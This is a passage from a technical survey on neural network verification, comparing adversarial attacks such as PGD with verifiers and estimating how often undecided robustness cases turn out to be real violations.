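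The study gave each method one hour and ten attempts per problem. PGD was the fastest of the four attacks and Nnenum the fastest of the three verifiers. In the hardest navigation problem, only about 0.003 percent of random simulations were unsafe. PGD found a real counterexample in 5 of its 10 attempts, taking 18 minutes on average, while Nnenum ran out of time. In a second navigation problem, with 0.07 percent unsafe simulations, PGD succeeded in 7 attempts after about 17 seconds, and Nnenum again timed out. But on a problem with two connected water tanks, Nnenum took 4 seconds and PGD took 997. The study describes the strengths of attacks and verifiers as complementary, and recommends trying both rather than ranking one above the other based on these results.

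FlexiFal can also train a simpler stand-in, which did better than both of these. It is a *decision tree*, a series of yes-or-no questions about the starting state and control inputs that ends in a predicted robustness value. The answers that lead to the lowest prediction define a small part of the input space, and FlexiFal runs random simulations there. If these find no violation, it adds them to the training data and builds a new tree. The tree found counterexamples for 33 of the 37 problems and the network for 14. Part of the gap is due to the network method handling only properties about reaching an unsafe state, which excluded 13 problems. On the other 24, the tree succeeded on 23 and the network on 14.

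The tree probably has an advantage because it predicts the robustness value directly and learns from new simulations near a suspected violation. The network has to predict the system's whole behaviour. When a counterexample turns out to be spurious, FlexiFal does not retrain the network but excludes only that input, which leaves very similar inputs in the search.

### Dividing the input space with Part-X

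A falsifier that finds no violation normally says nothing about where one might still be. Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021), in *Part-X*, address this with an algorithm that divides the input space into satisfying, violating and unclassified parts. It uses a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that predicts the robustness value at untested inputs and gives a standard error for each prediction. The error is small near tested inputs and larger elsewhere. Part-X works as follows:

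1. Start with the whole input space as one region.
2. Simulate a number of inputs spread over the region, then some more where the model expects low robustness values.
3. Fit a separate Gaussian process to the region and compute a range for the robustness value at many inputs in it.
4. If all the ranges lie above 0, label the region satisfying. If all lie below 0, label it violating.
5. Otherwise cut the region in two and repeat, until the tests run out or the pieces reach a minimum size.

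With the usual settings, each range extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the prediction. Suppose the lowest range in a region has a prediction of 0.8. If the standard error is 0.3, the range starts at 0.21 and Part-X labels the region as satisfying. If the standard error is 0.5, the range starts at −0.18 and Part-X splits the region. Part-X keeps testing labelled regions and withdraws a label if new results contradict it. Fitting a separate model to each region also helps with jumps like the one in the braking study.

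Pedrielli and colleagues prove limits on how much of the space gets the wrong label. They assume, among other things, that the robustness value is smooth within each of a number of pieces and that the parameters of the Gaussian process are known, although in practice Part-X estimates them from the tests. For one region with n tests, the guarantee can fail with a probability of up to

(ln(1/p) + ln(1/α) + 2 ln n + 1) / n,

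where α is a chosen significance level and p is a probability taken from the model. Even in the best case, p = 1, this is 0.28 for 40 tests and α = 0.05. The guarantee for ten such regions multiplies ten factors of 0.72, which leaves less than 4 percent. It therefore becomes useful only with far more tests per region.

In practice, Part-X is good at finding rare violations. Pedrielli and colleagues tried it on a simulated F-16 fighter with an automatic system for avoiding the ground. The inputs are the aircraft's initial roll, pitch and yaw, and the property is that its altitude stays above 0 for 15 seconds. For each starting altitude they ran Part-X 50 times with 5,000 simulations each, and compared it with random testing:

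| Starting altitude | Part-X runs that found a violation | Random runs that found a violation | Lowest altitude found by Part-X | Estimated violating volume (millionths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,300 ft | 50 | 50 | −38.46 ft | 687 |
| 2,338 ft | 35 | 15 | −0.45 ft | 4.89 |
| 2,338.2 ft | 23 | 6 | −0.25 ft | 4.17 |
| 2,338.4 ft | 4 | 0 | −0.04 ft | 3.34 |
| 2,338.5 ft | 0 | 0 | 0.06 ft | 3.06 |
| 2,350 ft | 0 | 0 | 11.62 ft | 0.004 |
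| 2,400 ft | 0 | 0 | 61.68 ft | 0 |

From a starting altitude of 2,338.4 feet, 250,000 random simulations found no violation, although one exists. Pedrielli and colleagues cite the same number of passed random tests to confirm that the system is safe from 2,400 feet. The lowest altitude found in runs from 2,400 feet, more than 60 feet above the ground, is better evidence that the system is safe from that height.

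At 2,338.5 feet, Part-X found no violation but estimated a small violating volume, with a confidence interval that includes 0. The estimate may well be a false alarm. The lowest altitude rises by almost one foot for each foot of starting altitude, so the aircraft probably just clears the ground. Pedrielli and colleagues let the engineer decide whether to accept the estimated risk or run more tests where the model predicts possible violations.

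Part-X can also miss a real violation. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* reports that, on an F-16 problem, FlexiFal's decision tree found a counterexample in all ten attempts, using 372 simulations on average, while Part-X found none.

### How an unclassified region differs from an undecided one

Part-X leaves a region unclassified when its model's range for the robustness value includes 0. As Part-X adds tests, these regions gather along the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs, so they are often a good place to look for violations. In a region that a verifier leaves undecided, by contrast, the robustness value may be far above 0.

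The more important difference is that a sound verifier has proved the rest of the space, while Part-X's satisfying regions carry only a statistical label. Suppose the robustness value is 1 everywhere except in a dip one thousandth of the region wide, where it falls to −0.1. Forty random tests all miss the dip about 96 percent of the time. When they do, the model predicts 1 everywhere with almost no error, and Part-X labels the region satisfying, which a sound verifier could never prove.

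An engineer who searches only Part-X's unclassified regions can therefore miss a violation that a search of a verifier's undecided regions could find. Part-X reduces this risk by reserving some tests in each round for regions it has already classified. But it distributes those tests according to its model's estimate of where violations are likely, so a region with an undetected dip gets very few.

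## How many undecided cases turn out to be violations?

Researchers can sometimes find out how many undecided cases are violations by settling them with a stronger tool. They take the instances that an incomplete verifier could not prove and an attack could not refute, run a complete verifier on them until it finishes, and count how often the property fails. Counting only the counterexamples that a search found can give too low a number, because the search may have missed some.

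The undecided cases consist of M violations that the attack missed and S safe cases that the verifier failed to prove, so the share of violations among them is M/(M + S). This differs from the attack's *miss rate*, which is M divided by the total number of violations. Suppose the property fails in 200 of 1,000 cases and the attack misses 10 percent of these, so M = 20. With the same attack, half of the undecided cases are violations if the verifier leaves 20 safe cases unproved, but only 5 percent are if it leaves 380.

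### Four digit classifiers, settled completely

Tjeng and colleagues published figures that allow this calculation for four classifiers of handwritten digits. The classifiers have the same design but were trained to withstand changes within different radii (0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 per pixel, where pixel values run from 0 to 1). For each classifier, they report the share of the 10,000 test images on which PGD found a violation and the share that an earlier incomplete verifier failed to certify. Their new complete verifier then determined whether each image had a violation.

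At radius 0.4, the earlier verifier left 62.49 percent of the images uncertified, and PGD found violations for 39.22 percent. The difference, 23.27 percent of the test set, was undecided. The complete verifier found violations for 48.98 percent of the images, including every image that PGD had refuted. So 48.98 − 39.22 = 9.76 percent of the test set were undecided images with a violation, which is 42 percent of the undecided ones. The same subtraction gives, in percent of the test set:

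| Radius | Refuted by PGD | Not certified earlier | Undecided | Truly violated | Violated but missed by PGD | Share of undecided images violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.11 | 5.82 | 1.71 | 4.38 | 0.27 | 16% |
| 0.2 | 9.54 | 17.50 | 7.96 | 10.68 | 1.14 | 14% |
| 0.3 | 22.70 | 35.03 | 12.33 | 25.79 | 3.09 | 25% |
| 0.4 | 39.22 | 62.49 | 23.27 | 48.98 | 9.76 | 42% |

Chance could easily explain the gap between 16 and 14 percent, since the 16 percent figure comes from 27 violations among 171 images, but it could not explain the rise to 42 percent.

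PGD's miss rate rose with the radius too. Images that a classifier gets wrong even when unchanged count as violations here, and no attack can miss those. Excluding these images, PGD missed 11, 18, 21 and 43 percent of the violations.

To see which violations PGD misses, Tjeng and colleagues grouped the images by distance to the nearest violation. With one random start per image, PGD nearly always succeeded when this distance was small, but its success rate fell sharply as the distance approached the radius. Their explanation is that PGD can usually reach a violation near the edge of the region from only a small set of start points. They also point out that somebody could train a network whose nearest violations mostly lie just inside the radius, and it would look robust under PGD without being so.

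These percentages reflect the attacks and verifiers used at the time. An attack with many restarts or several losses would have missed fewer violations, which would lower the share of undecided cases that are violations. But today's verifiers would have proved more of the safe images, which would raise it. We can't tell from the table which effect would be larger.

### When the complete verifier runs out of time

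The same calculation for other classifiers gives a range where the complete verifier timed out on some images:

| Classifier and training | Radius | Undecided (% of test set) | Share of undecided images violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, larger network, trained with the earlier verifier's bound | 0.1 | 1.83 | 6–7% |
| Digits, trained on PGD attacks | 0.1 | 6.38 | 11% |
| Digits, trained with a semidefinite bound | 0.1 | 23.26 | 12–67% |
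| Digits, larger network, trained with the earlier verifier's bound | 0.3 | 22.28 | 20% |
| Colour photographs, small network | 2/255 | 5.36 | 30–37% |
| Colour photographs, large network | 8/255 | 2.00 | 39–54% |

The digit classifier from the first section has the widest range. PGD and the earlier verifier left 2,326 of its images undecided. The complete verifier refuted 285 of these, proved 768 and timed out on 1,273.

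A side experiment hints at where in the range the true value lies. Tjeng and colleagues pruned this network by setting the smallest 80 percent of the weights in its first layer and the smallest 25 percent in its second to zero. Its ordinary error barely changed, but the share of timeouts fell from 16.45 to 3.23 percent, which put its error under attack between 15.03 and 18.26 percent. If the original network's error under attack is also within those bounds, between 15 and 29 percent of its undecided images were violations. This is only an indication, because pruning produced a different network.

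Another experiment shows how many of a complete verifier's timeouts are violations. With a commercial solver, the verifier settled every image for the first classifier in the earlier table, where the true error is 4.38 percent. With the free solver GLPK, it found violations for only 3.50 percent and left 3.80 percent undecided, so 88 of the 380 undecided images, or 23 percent, were violations. PGD had found 411 violations on this classifier and the verifier with GLPK only 350, so running even this simple attack on the timeouts would have caught at least 61 of those 88.

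### Pairs of networks

In *Verification-Aided Deep Ensemble Selection*, Amir, Zelazny and colleagues (2022) compared attacks with a complete verifier on many more instances. They wanted to build ensembles, groups of networks that classify an image jointly, from members that rarely make the same mistake. They therefore checked whether the same small change to an image could make two networks both misclassify it.

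They trained ten small networks on digits and ten on pictures of clothing, and formed all 45 pairs in each group. For each pair they tested 200 images at six radii, for a total of 108,000 instances. They searched for violations with three attacks, adapted from older attacks related to PGD, and ran the verifier Marabou on the same instances with a limit of two hours each. The table compares Marabou with the strongest of the three attacks. The last two columns assume that Marabou also refuted every instance that the attack refuted.

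| | Instances | Refuted by the attack | Refuted by the verifier | Miss rate | Share violated among instances the attack left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 54,000 | 5,574 | 16,826 | 67% | 23% |
| Clothing | 54,000 | 22,129 | 33,152 | 33% | 35% |
| Both | 108,000 | 27,703 | 49,978 | 45% | 28% |

The attack did far worse on the digits, but violations made up a smaller share of the instances where it found no counterexample, because the digits had fewer violations to begin with. These instances are also not undecided cases in the strict sense, because no quick bound had first removed the ones that were easy to prove. Removing them would have raised the share of violations.

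Because the attack missed violations, it underestimated how often ensemble members share mistakes. In one ensemble of five digit networks, two members shared a mistake in an average of 17 percent of cases according to the attack and 45 percent according to the verifier.

The attack and the verifier both typically took a few seconds per digit pair, so a lack of computing time does not explain why the attack failed. Running times are this short only for very small networks. When Amir and colleagues verified ensembles of five digit-recognition networks, 35 percent of the queries timed out after 24 hours, compared with roughly 1 percent of queries about pairs.

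### What a simple tool leaves open in 2026

SuperSimple runs PGD and then tries a bound without splitting, so it is a convenient modern stand-in for an attack combined with an incomplete verifier. Ladner and colleagues report that it found 1,007 violations and 544 proofs in the main track of the 2026 competition, while the winner, α,β-CROWN, found 1,182 violations and 1,982 proofs.

The difference of 175 violations overstates what SuperSimple's search missed. Of these, 95 come from benchmarks for which SuperSimple has no results, perhaps because it could not run the networks. Another 14, all from SAT ReLU (a benchmark of logic puzzles encoded as networks), probably correspond to answers that the competition scored as incorrect.

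Comparing the totals benchmark by benchmark gives a fairer count. On the 16 benchmarks where SuperSimple settled anything, it left 1,250 instances open. Other tools refuted at least 67 of them, or 5 percent. α,β-CROWN proved about 1,060, and about 120 stayed open. (The 67 is a minimum because it assumes that the tool with the most violations on a benchmark also found all of SuperSimple's.)

Of these 67 violations, 45 come from SoundnessBench, which was designed to catch faulty verifiers and contains planted counterexamples that PGD has trouble finding. SuperSimple found none of them. It left 49 SoundnessBench instances open, and 92 percent of those were violations. Without this benchmark, the count drops to 22 out of 1,201, or about 2 percent.

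Nine of the 22 are ACAS Xu instances. Three of these are among the first 55 instances in the competition's list of individual running times, and α,β-CROWN refuted each in less than half a second. Proving most ACAS Xu properties takes longer than that, so a different search, α,β-CROWN's own attack, was presumably enough to find these violations. SobolBox, the black-box search tool, also refuted one of the three, in 0.42 seconds.

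### The same instances after different tools

The safeNLP benchmark separates the effect of the tool from that of the instances. It has 1,080 instances about small networks that classify sentences, with each sentence represented by 30 numbers. The property is that all points in a box around a sentence's paraphrases get the same class. α,β-CROWN and the runner-up, Vibecheck, both settled every instance, finding that the property holds in 418 and fails in 662. Their results therefore show which of the instances that other tools left undecided are violations. The table omits three tools that gave incorrect answers on this benchmark.

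| Tool | Proved | Refuted | Left open | Violations among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperSimple | 161 | 662 | 257 | 0 (0%) |
| Bright | 278 | 659 | 143 | 3 (2%) |
| PyRAT | 387 | 660 | 33 | 2 (6%) |
| n2v | 161 | 644 | 275 | 18 (7%) |
| NNV | 254 | 645 | 181 | 17 (9%) |
| CORA | 258 | 639 | 183 | 23 (13%) |
| ACT | 139 | 585 | 356 | 77 (22%) |
| SobolBox | 0 | 203 | 877 | 459 (52%) |

SuperSimple and n2v proved the same number of instances and both use PGD, but n2v's search missed 18 violations, while SuperSimple's missed none. PyRAT missed only 2, but these make up 6 percent of its undecided cases because it proved nearly everything else.

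SobolBox did badly here, perhaps because 30 inputs are too many for its sampling or because the 20-second limit per instance was too short. It did much better on networks with two to five inputs. It reported that 204 properties hold without proving them, and other tools have proved at least 203 of these. Of all its answers, two were counted as incorrect, both on a benchmark of image-generating networks. In both cases it had probably reported that a property holds when it doesn't. It gave no answer for 29 ACAS Xu instances, 5 of which (17 percent) were violations.

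### Cases selected for being undecided

For two other benchmarks, the proposers did the first half of the experiment themselves. One benchmark uses networks that predict how to run a power grid, and its proposers adjusted the problems until a simple PGD attack no longer found violations easily. Of its 69 instances, α,β-CROWN proved 62, refuted 6 (9 percent) and did not decide 1. SuperSimple's PGD found none of the 6 violations, as expected for problems adjusted to resist PGD.

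For a set of small vision transformers, the proposers removed the images on which PGD found a counterexample within 1,000 restarts and those that a quick bound could prove. The remaining 200 instances were still undecided after a much stronger attack than the one in Tjeng and colleagues' experiment. α,β-CROWN then proved 123 of them, and no tool refuted any, so between 0 and 38.5 percent are violations.

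The 77 instances that only one tool, ACT, claimed to prove are better treated as undecided. ACT declared that all 200 properties hold and received full marks, which would narrow that range to zero violations. But ACT gave 10 incorrect answers on other benchmarks, and the organisers can mark a claim that a property holds as wrong only if another tool produces a counterexample. Every count of errors in the competition, including SobolBox's two, may be too low for the same reason.

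It also limits what we can learn from the winner's results. α,β-CROWN left 208 instances undecided, and the benchmark totals show that other tools refuted only one of them, an image classification problem. Some of the other 207 may still be unsafe, since no tool has a trustworthy verdict for most of them.

### Timeouts that nobody has settled

The largest set of undecided cases comes from the six certified classifiers in the first section, where the verifier timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 properties. The classifiers come in pairs, a standard network and a wider one. For each classifier, the table gives the share of test images it classifies correctly, the share the verifier proved robust, and the share that timed out. The last column adds the previous two to give the robustness if every timeout were safe.

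| Images and radius | Network | Correct | Proved robust | Timed out | Robust at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
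| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

In the first pair, the standard network's proved figure is almost six percentage points higher, but the wide network would be two points ahead if all the timeouts were safe. The proved figures alone therefore can't show which network is more robust.

The competition's benchmark of 60 instances includes 18 of these timeouts. No tool found more than 11 violations among the 60, and SuperSimple found that many with PGD. α,β-CROWN proved 27 instances and left 22 open. These results show no sign of violations that only a compute-heavy search could find, but they are weak evidence because the sample is small and most of the hardest instances are still open.

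The figure was much higher in the comparison by Ren and colleagues, which used a different selection of instances. At least 29 percent of the problems that α,β-CROWN left undecided there had counterexamples.

### Why the rates differ so much

The training method mainly affects how many safe cases a verifier fails to prove. Among Tjeng and colleagues' digit classifiers at radius 0.1, the small one trained with the earlier verifier's bound had 144 safe images that this verifier could not certify. The one trained on PGD attacks had 567, although it also had a different design and was checked with a different verifier. Training on PGD attacks reduces the number of violations that PGD finds, but it does not make the remaining images easier to prove safe. The extra unproved images lower the share of undecided cases that are violations. This is one reason the share was lower for the PGD-trained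 classifier (11 percent against 16), even though PGD missed more violations on it (71 against 27).

A larger radius gives both the attack and the verifier a larger region to cover. Between the classifiers for radii 0.1 and 0.4, missed violations grew about 36-fold, from 27 to 976, while unproved safe images grew about 9-fold, from 144 to 1,351. Violations made up a larger share of the undecided cases because the attack's performance worsened faster than the verifier's. This pattern need not hold for other classifiers. Among the certified CIFAR-10 classifiers, those for the larger radius had far fewer timeouts. Each had learned to withstand its own radius, and training for the larger one probably produced a simpler network that is easier to bound but much less accurate.

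The strength of the attack has the most direct effect on how many undecided cases turn out to be violations, as safeNLP shows, but that strength depends on the network. The traffic-sign classifiers with zero gradients are an extreme example. PyRAT refuted one of the 45 instances and left 44 undecided, while α,β-CROWN refuted 36. At least 35 of PyRAT's 44 undecided cases, or about 80 percent, were therefore violations.

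Published rates range from 0 to 92 percent, so none of them can replace a measurement on the system at hand. An engineer can estimate the rate by running a complete verifier for much longer on a random sample of the undecided cases. The estimate is reliable only if the verifier settles nearly all of the sample, because the cases it settles first may not be typical. For the digit classifier with 2,326 undecided images, 27 percent of the images that the complete verifier settled were violations, but the rate across all 2,326 could be anywhere from 12 to 67 percent.

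## What does a failed search say about a case that stays undecided?

A *remaining case* is one where a verifier has failed to prove a property and an attack has failed to refute it. The failed attack doesn't prove that the property holds, but it can be evidence that it does. The evidence is stronger if the same attack rarely fails when a violation exists.

### Why a failed attack is not a proof

Gokavarapu and colleagues prove that for any randomised attack that tries N inputs, there are a model and a property such that the property fails, yet the attack returns "safe" with a probability arbitrarily close to 1. Their proof uses inputs between 0 and 1, the property f(x) ≤ 0, and a function f that is 1 on a small set B of total length ε and 0 everywhere else. The probability that N random samples all miss B is (1 − ε)^N, the formula from the first section. If ε is 0.00001, 1,000 samples all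 miss B with a probability of at least 99 percent.

The formula assumes independent samples, but the proposition also covers attacks that use earlier results to choose later inputs, so those attacks need a separate counting argument. The function is flat outside B, so every miss gives the same result, and until an attack hits B it tries the same inputs as it would on a function that is 0 everywhere. If the inputs are divided into 100,000 equal pieces, an attack that tries 1,000 inputs reaches at most 1,000 of them, so at least one piece has a 1 percent or lower probability of being reached. If B is that piece, the attack misses it at least 99 percent of the time.

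A fast attack that always finds a counterexample when there is one is unlikely to exist for ordinary ReLU classifiers either. In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) showed that Katz and colleagues' NP-completeness result also holds for the special case of attacking a classifier. They built classifiers that compute logical formulas, so finding a counterexample means solving the formula.

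Gokavarapu and colleagues name two assumptions that would justify inferring from a failed search that no violation exists. One is a minimum size for the violating set. If any violation had to cover at least 1 percent of the region, the chance that 1,000 random samples would all miss it is only 0.004 percent. The other is that the search provably covers the whole region. For the network y = 1.5 − |x| on [−1, 1], five tests are enough if we know that y changes by at most 1 per unit of x. At −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 the lowest y is 0.5, and no input is more than 0.25 away from a test, so y is at least 0.25 everywhere. But for an image with 3,072 values, testing every combination of just two settings per value would take 2^3,072 tests.

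### A violation that gradients do not point to

A small change to this network creates a violation that is easy to miss. Let

y = 1.5 − |x| − s(x),

where s is a triangular spike of height 2 and width 0.001, centred at x = 0.5. Three more ReLUs are enough to compute it:

s(x) = 4,000·[ReLU(x − 0.4995) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(x − 0.5005)].

At x = 0.5, y = 1.5 − 0.5 − 2 = −1. The property y > 0 fails wherever the spike is higher than about 1. This interval is about 0.0005 wide, or 0.025 percent of the region. A thousand uniform samples all miss it about 78 percent of the time, and ten thousand all miss it 8 percent of the time.

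PGD does little better. Outside the spike, the slope of y is the same as in the safe network, so PGD moves to the nearer end of the region and stops at y = 0.5. It finds the violation only if a start point or a step lands on it. At the edge of the spike, the slope points to the middle, but the default step in MathWorks' interface is one eighth of the region's width, or 0.25, and overshoots it. The attack's output is then the same as for the safe network.

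Both ways of covering the whole region find the spike. The slope of y now reaches 4,001, so the same argument now requires about 8,000 tests instead of five, spaced closely enough to hit the violation. A verifier that splits on ReLUs has at most five linear pieces to check. A large network has far too many pieces to check, which is why the case was undecided.

Real networks can have violations like this. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) describes one for a classifier trained to be robust, tested on an image of an 8. With changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, 200 steps of PGD from 10 random starts found no counterexample, but an exact solver found an image that the classifier labels as a 2. In a plot of the plane through PGD's best point and the solver's counterexample, the violation appears only in a corner of the region, and the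 gradient does not reliably point towards it.

### How much a failed search lowers the risk

Let p be the share of violations among the cases that the verifier could not prove, before any attack, and let m be the attack's miss rate. Out of 1,000 unproved cases, 1,000p are violated and the attack misses 1,000pm of these. All 1,000(1 − p) safe cases remain too, since they have no counterexample to find. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a remaining case is violated is therefore

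pm / (pm + 1 − p).

For example, on the digit classifier that Tjeng and colleagues tested at radius 0.4, the earlier verifier failed to certify 6,249 of the 10,000 images. Of these, 4,898 were violated, so p = 0.784. PGD missed 976 of the violations, so m = 0.199. The formula gives 0.42, which necessarily matches the 42 percent counted in the previous section because p and m come from the same images. PGD's failure therefore lowered the chance of a violation from 78 to 42 percent. This is the frequency of violations among images that the verifier could not certify and PGD could not attack, and the calculation cannot identify which of those images are violated.

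If we leave out the 2,613 images that the classifier gets wrong even without any change, p is 0.63 and m is 0.43, but the result is still 0.42. An engineer can include these images or leave them out, as long as p and m refer to the same cases.

The table shows the chance that a remaining case is violated for other values:

| Violated before the attack (p) | m = 1% | m = 6% | m = 20% | m = 67% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
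| 10% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 2% | 7% |
| 50% | 1% | 6% | 17% | 40% |
| 78.4% | 4% | 18% | 42% | 71% |

The three larger miss rates all come from real digit classifiers. Tjeng and colleagues' figures give 6 percent at radius 0.1 and 20 percent at radius 0.4, and the strongest attack that Amir and colleagues ran on pairs of digit networks missed 67 percent. An engineer who measured m at radius 0.1 and used it at radius 0.4 would have estimated 18 percent instead of 42 percent.

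### Why p and m do not carry over from easy cases

The value of p depends on the verifier, because each remaining case is more likely to be a violation when the verifier has proved more of the safe ones. On safeNLP, the benchmark of sentence classifiers, n2v's verifier left 257 safe instances unproved, so the 18 violations that its search missed made up 7 percent of its remaining cases. PyRAT's verifier left only 31 safe instances unproved. If n2v's search had run after PyRAT's verifier, the same 18 violations would have made up 37 percent of the remaining cases.

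The miss rate depends on which violations an engineer measures it on. Verifiers easily prove properties whose lowest margin is far above 0, and attacks easily refute properties that fail on much of the region, so the cases left undecided tend to have a lowest margin just above or just below 0. PGD misses more violations in these cases, as Tjeng and colleagues found for images whose nearest violation was close to the edge of the region. They also found that, at the same distance to the nearest violation, PGD did worse against networks trained for a larger radius. A miss rate measured on one network can therefore be too low for another, even if the violations are just as far away.

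Failed proofs and failed attacks may also have a common cause. According to *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (2026), a proof may become difficult where the violating parts of the region are thin or interlaced with other parts. An attack is less likely to hit a thin part. If this theory is right, violations that attacks miss will be more common in cases where the proof failed than in cases overall.

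Miss rates can vary widely among larger networks. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked 42 pretrained image networks with 10 and then 200 steps of PGD. One network, ViT-B/16, withstood the short attack on 60.1 percent of the images it had classified correctly, but the long attack on only 8.4 percent. The short attack therefore missed at least 56 percent of the violations. For another network, DINO ViT-S/16, the extra steps lowered the share that withstood the attack by only 2.0 percentage points. The share of images that withstood the short attack did not predict the size of the drop (rank correlation −0.006).

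The path of the short attack gives a clue about whether a longer one would succeed. Huang and colleagues measure what they call *drift*, which is how much further the attack lowered the margin after one large first step, divided by the drop that the slope at the original image predicts. Suppose two images each have a predicted drop of 4 and end the short attack with a margin of 1. On one image, the first step lowers the margin from 5 to 1 and later steps don't lower it further, so the drift is 0. On the other, the first step lowers it from 6 to 3 and later steps bring it down to 1, so the drift is 0.5. The second image is more likely to fail under a longer attack, because following the curve of the network was still lowering its margin.

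Across the 42 networks, the median drift had a rank correlation of 0.811 with the drop. Seventeen networks lost at least 20 percentage points under the long attack. Choosing the 11 networks with the highest drift for the long attack would have found 11 of these 17, compared with 5 if the 11 were chosen by their results under the short attack. Drift is also informative for single images. In one network, Huang and colleagues compared images with similar results after 10 steps. Of the images where both the drift and the first step's shortfall against the prediction were low, 91.7 percent withstood 200 steps, compared with 33.3 percent of those where both were high.

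An engineer can use drift to decide which remaining cases to attack for longer, but low drift does not show that a case is safe. In the spike example, drift is 0 outside the spike because y falls in a straight line there. A 200-step attack also does not measure the true miss rate. In a test on five of the networks, a 500-step attack broke 27.9 percent of the images of the second kind that had withstood 200 steps.

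### Attacks that fail together

Engineers often respond to a failed attack by running it again or adding another. But some violations are harder to find than others, and similar attacks tend to miss the same ones, so their miss rates can't simply be multiplied. Two attacks that each miss 10 percent of violations would together miss 1 percent only if they failed independently.

Suppose that 90 of 100 violations are easy and 10 are hard. Attack A misses an easy one 1 percent of the time and a hard one 90 percent of the time. Attack B works differently and misses 50 percent of the easy ones but only 10 percent of the hard ones. The expected numbers are:

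| Search | Easy violations missed | Hard violations missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A once | 0.9 | 9 | 9.9% |
| A twice | 0.01 | 8.1 | 8.1% |
| B once | 45 | 1 | 46% |
| A, then B | 0.45 | 0.9 | 1.4% |

Running A again hardly helps, because almost everything it missed the first time is hard for it to find. B is by far the better choice for a second search, even though it is much worse than A on its own.

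Software testers have studied the same problem. *A literature survey of the quality economics of defect-detection techniques* (2016) describes Littlewood and colleagues' "difficulty function", which gives the chance that a technique misses each particular fault. According to the survey, a single average for each technique is a coarse approximation that hides how techniques differ. *A model and sensitivity analysis of the quality economics of defect-detection techniques* (2016) uses the covariance of two techniques' difficulty functions to describe how similar the techniques are. If chance affects the two independently on any given fault, the share of faults that both miss is the product of their miss rates plus this covariance. In the example, the covariance adds 7.1 percentage points to that share when A runs twice and subtracts 3.2 when B follows A.

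Amir and colleagues' three attacks were all variants of one gradient method. On the digit pairs, they missed 92, 77 and 67 percent of the violations that the verifier found. Together they would have missed 36 percent even if no two attacks had found the same violation.

Random restarts of PGD also share a weakness, because each one follows the gradient from its starting point. *MixTrain* (2018) used interval bounds to choose starting points in parts of the region that might contain a violation. Against networks trained on PGD attacks, this raised the success rate by up to 40 percent compared with random starts.

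Extra steps stop helping once PGD has entered a cycle, like the one between 0.35 and 0.65 in an earlier example. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) detects such cycles and ends the attack. On several ImageNet networks, this often cut the number of steps to about a tenth without weakening the attack. So 10,000 failed steps may be no more evidence than 1,000. On ViT-B/16, however, PGD was evidently still making progress after 10 steps.

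Marro and Lombardi tested how much each attack adds to a pool of seven. They used the pool to estimate the distance from an image to its nearest counterexample and compared the estimates with exact values. Dropping the two simplest methods, a single gradient step and random noise, barely changed how well the estimates tracked the exact values. A well-chosen pool of three did almost as well as all seven in most settings. Marro and Lombardi concluded that the choice of attacks matters more than their number.

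### Measuring the miss rate

Since p and m vary so much, an engineer has to measure them on cases that resemble the remaining ones:

1. Choose a network, a type of property and a radius, and run the verifier with its usual time limit.
2. Draw a random sample of the cases it fails to prove.
3. Run the attack on the sample with the same settings as in the real search.
4. Run a complete verifier on the sample for much longer, until it has settled as many cases as possible.
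5. Compute p as the share of the sample that is violated, and m as the share of those violations that the attack missed.

The sample has to be fairly large. Finding all of 50 violations doesn't show that m is 0, because an attack that misses 6 percent of violations would still find all 50 about 5 percent of the time. With p = 0.784 and a miss rate of 6 percent, 18 percent of the remaining cases are violated.

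The direct count on a random sample of remaining cases, described in the previous section, does not require p or m. But knowing p and m separately lets the engineer predict what a better verifier or a different attack would change.

An attack can also estimate how far an input is from its nearest counterexample. Marro and Lombardi let their attacks search for the nearest counterexample at any distance, then used Tjeng and colleagues' verifier to find the true nearest one. They tested about 2,250 images each from a digit dataset and a photograph dataset, with nine small networks per dataset. The attacks overestimated the distance by 2.0 to 4.7 percent on average, depending on the dataset and the attack settings, and the error was regular enough to correct for.

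Suppose the radius is 0.1 and attacks overestimate the distance by 4 percent on average. If the nearest counterexample they find is at 0.15, the true distance is probably about 0.144 and the property probably holds. If the nearest is at 0.103, the corrected distance is 0.099, so there is probably a violation inside the region even though the attacks found none. The error in a single case can be larger than the average. In *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities* (2022), a verifier-based search found closer counterexamples than the strong Carlini-Wagner attack for 85.2 percent of the instances. It reduced the distance by a median of 6 percent and at most 14 percent. A counterexample found at 0.11 is therefore too close to the region to give much confidence that the property holds.

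The lowest margin that PGD reached is harder to use in this way. *E-Globe* (2026) compared this margin with the true minimum for 100 photographs. Even on images where PGD found a counterexample, its margin was often more than 0.2 from the true minimum, while a different optimisation method stayed within 0.005.

The distance method also fails on the spike. An attack that starts at the centre of the region and follows the slope of 1.5 − |x| finds its first counterexample at a distance of 1.5, outside the region's radius of 1. The nearest counterexample is about 0.5 from the centre.

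### The cases that no verifier settles

The main objection to this kind of calibration is that it uses only the cases that a complete verifier can settle, while the engineer wants to know about those it can't. Marro and Lombardi left out every example for which the verifier did not find the exact distance, on average 11.95 percent of the digits and 16.30 percent of the photographs. Their networks were also small, with at most about 80,000 parameters. If attacks do worse on the excluded examples, the true error is larger than the one they measured.

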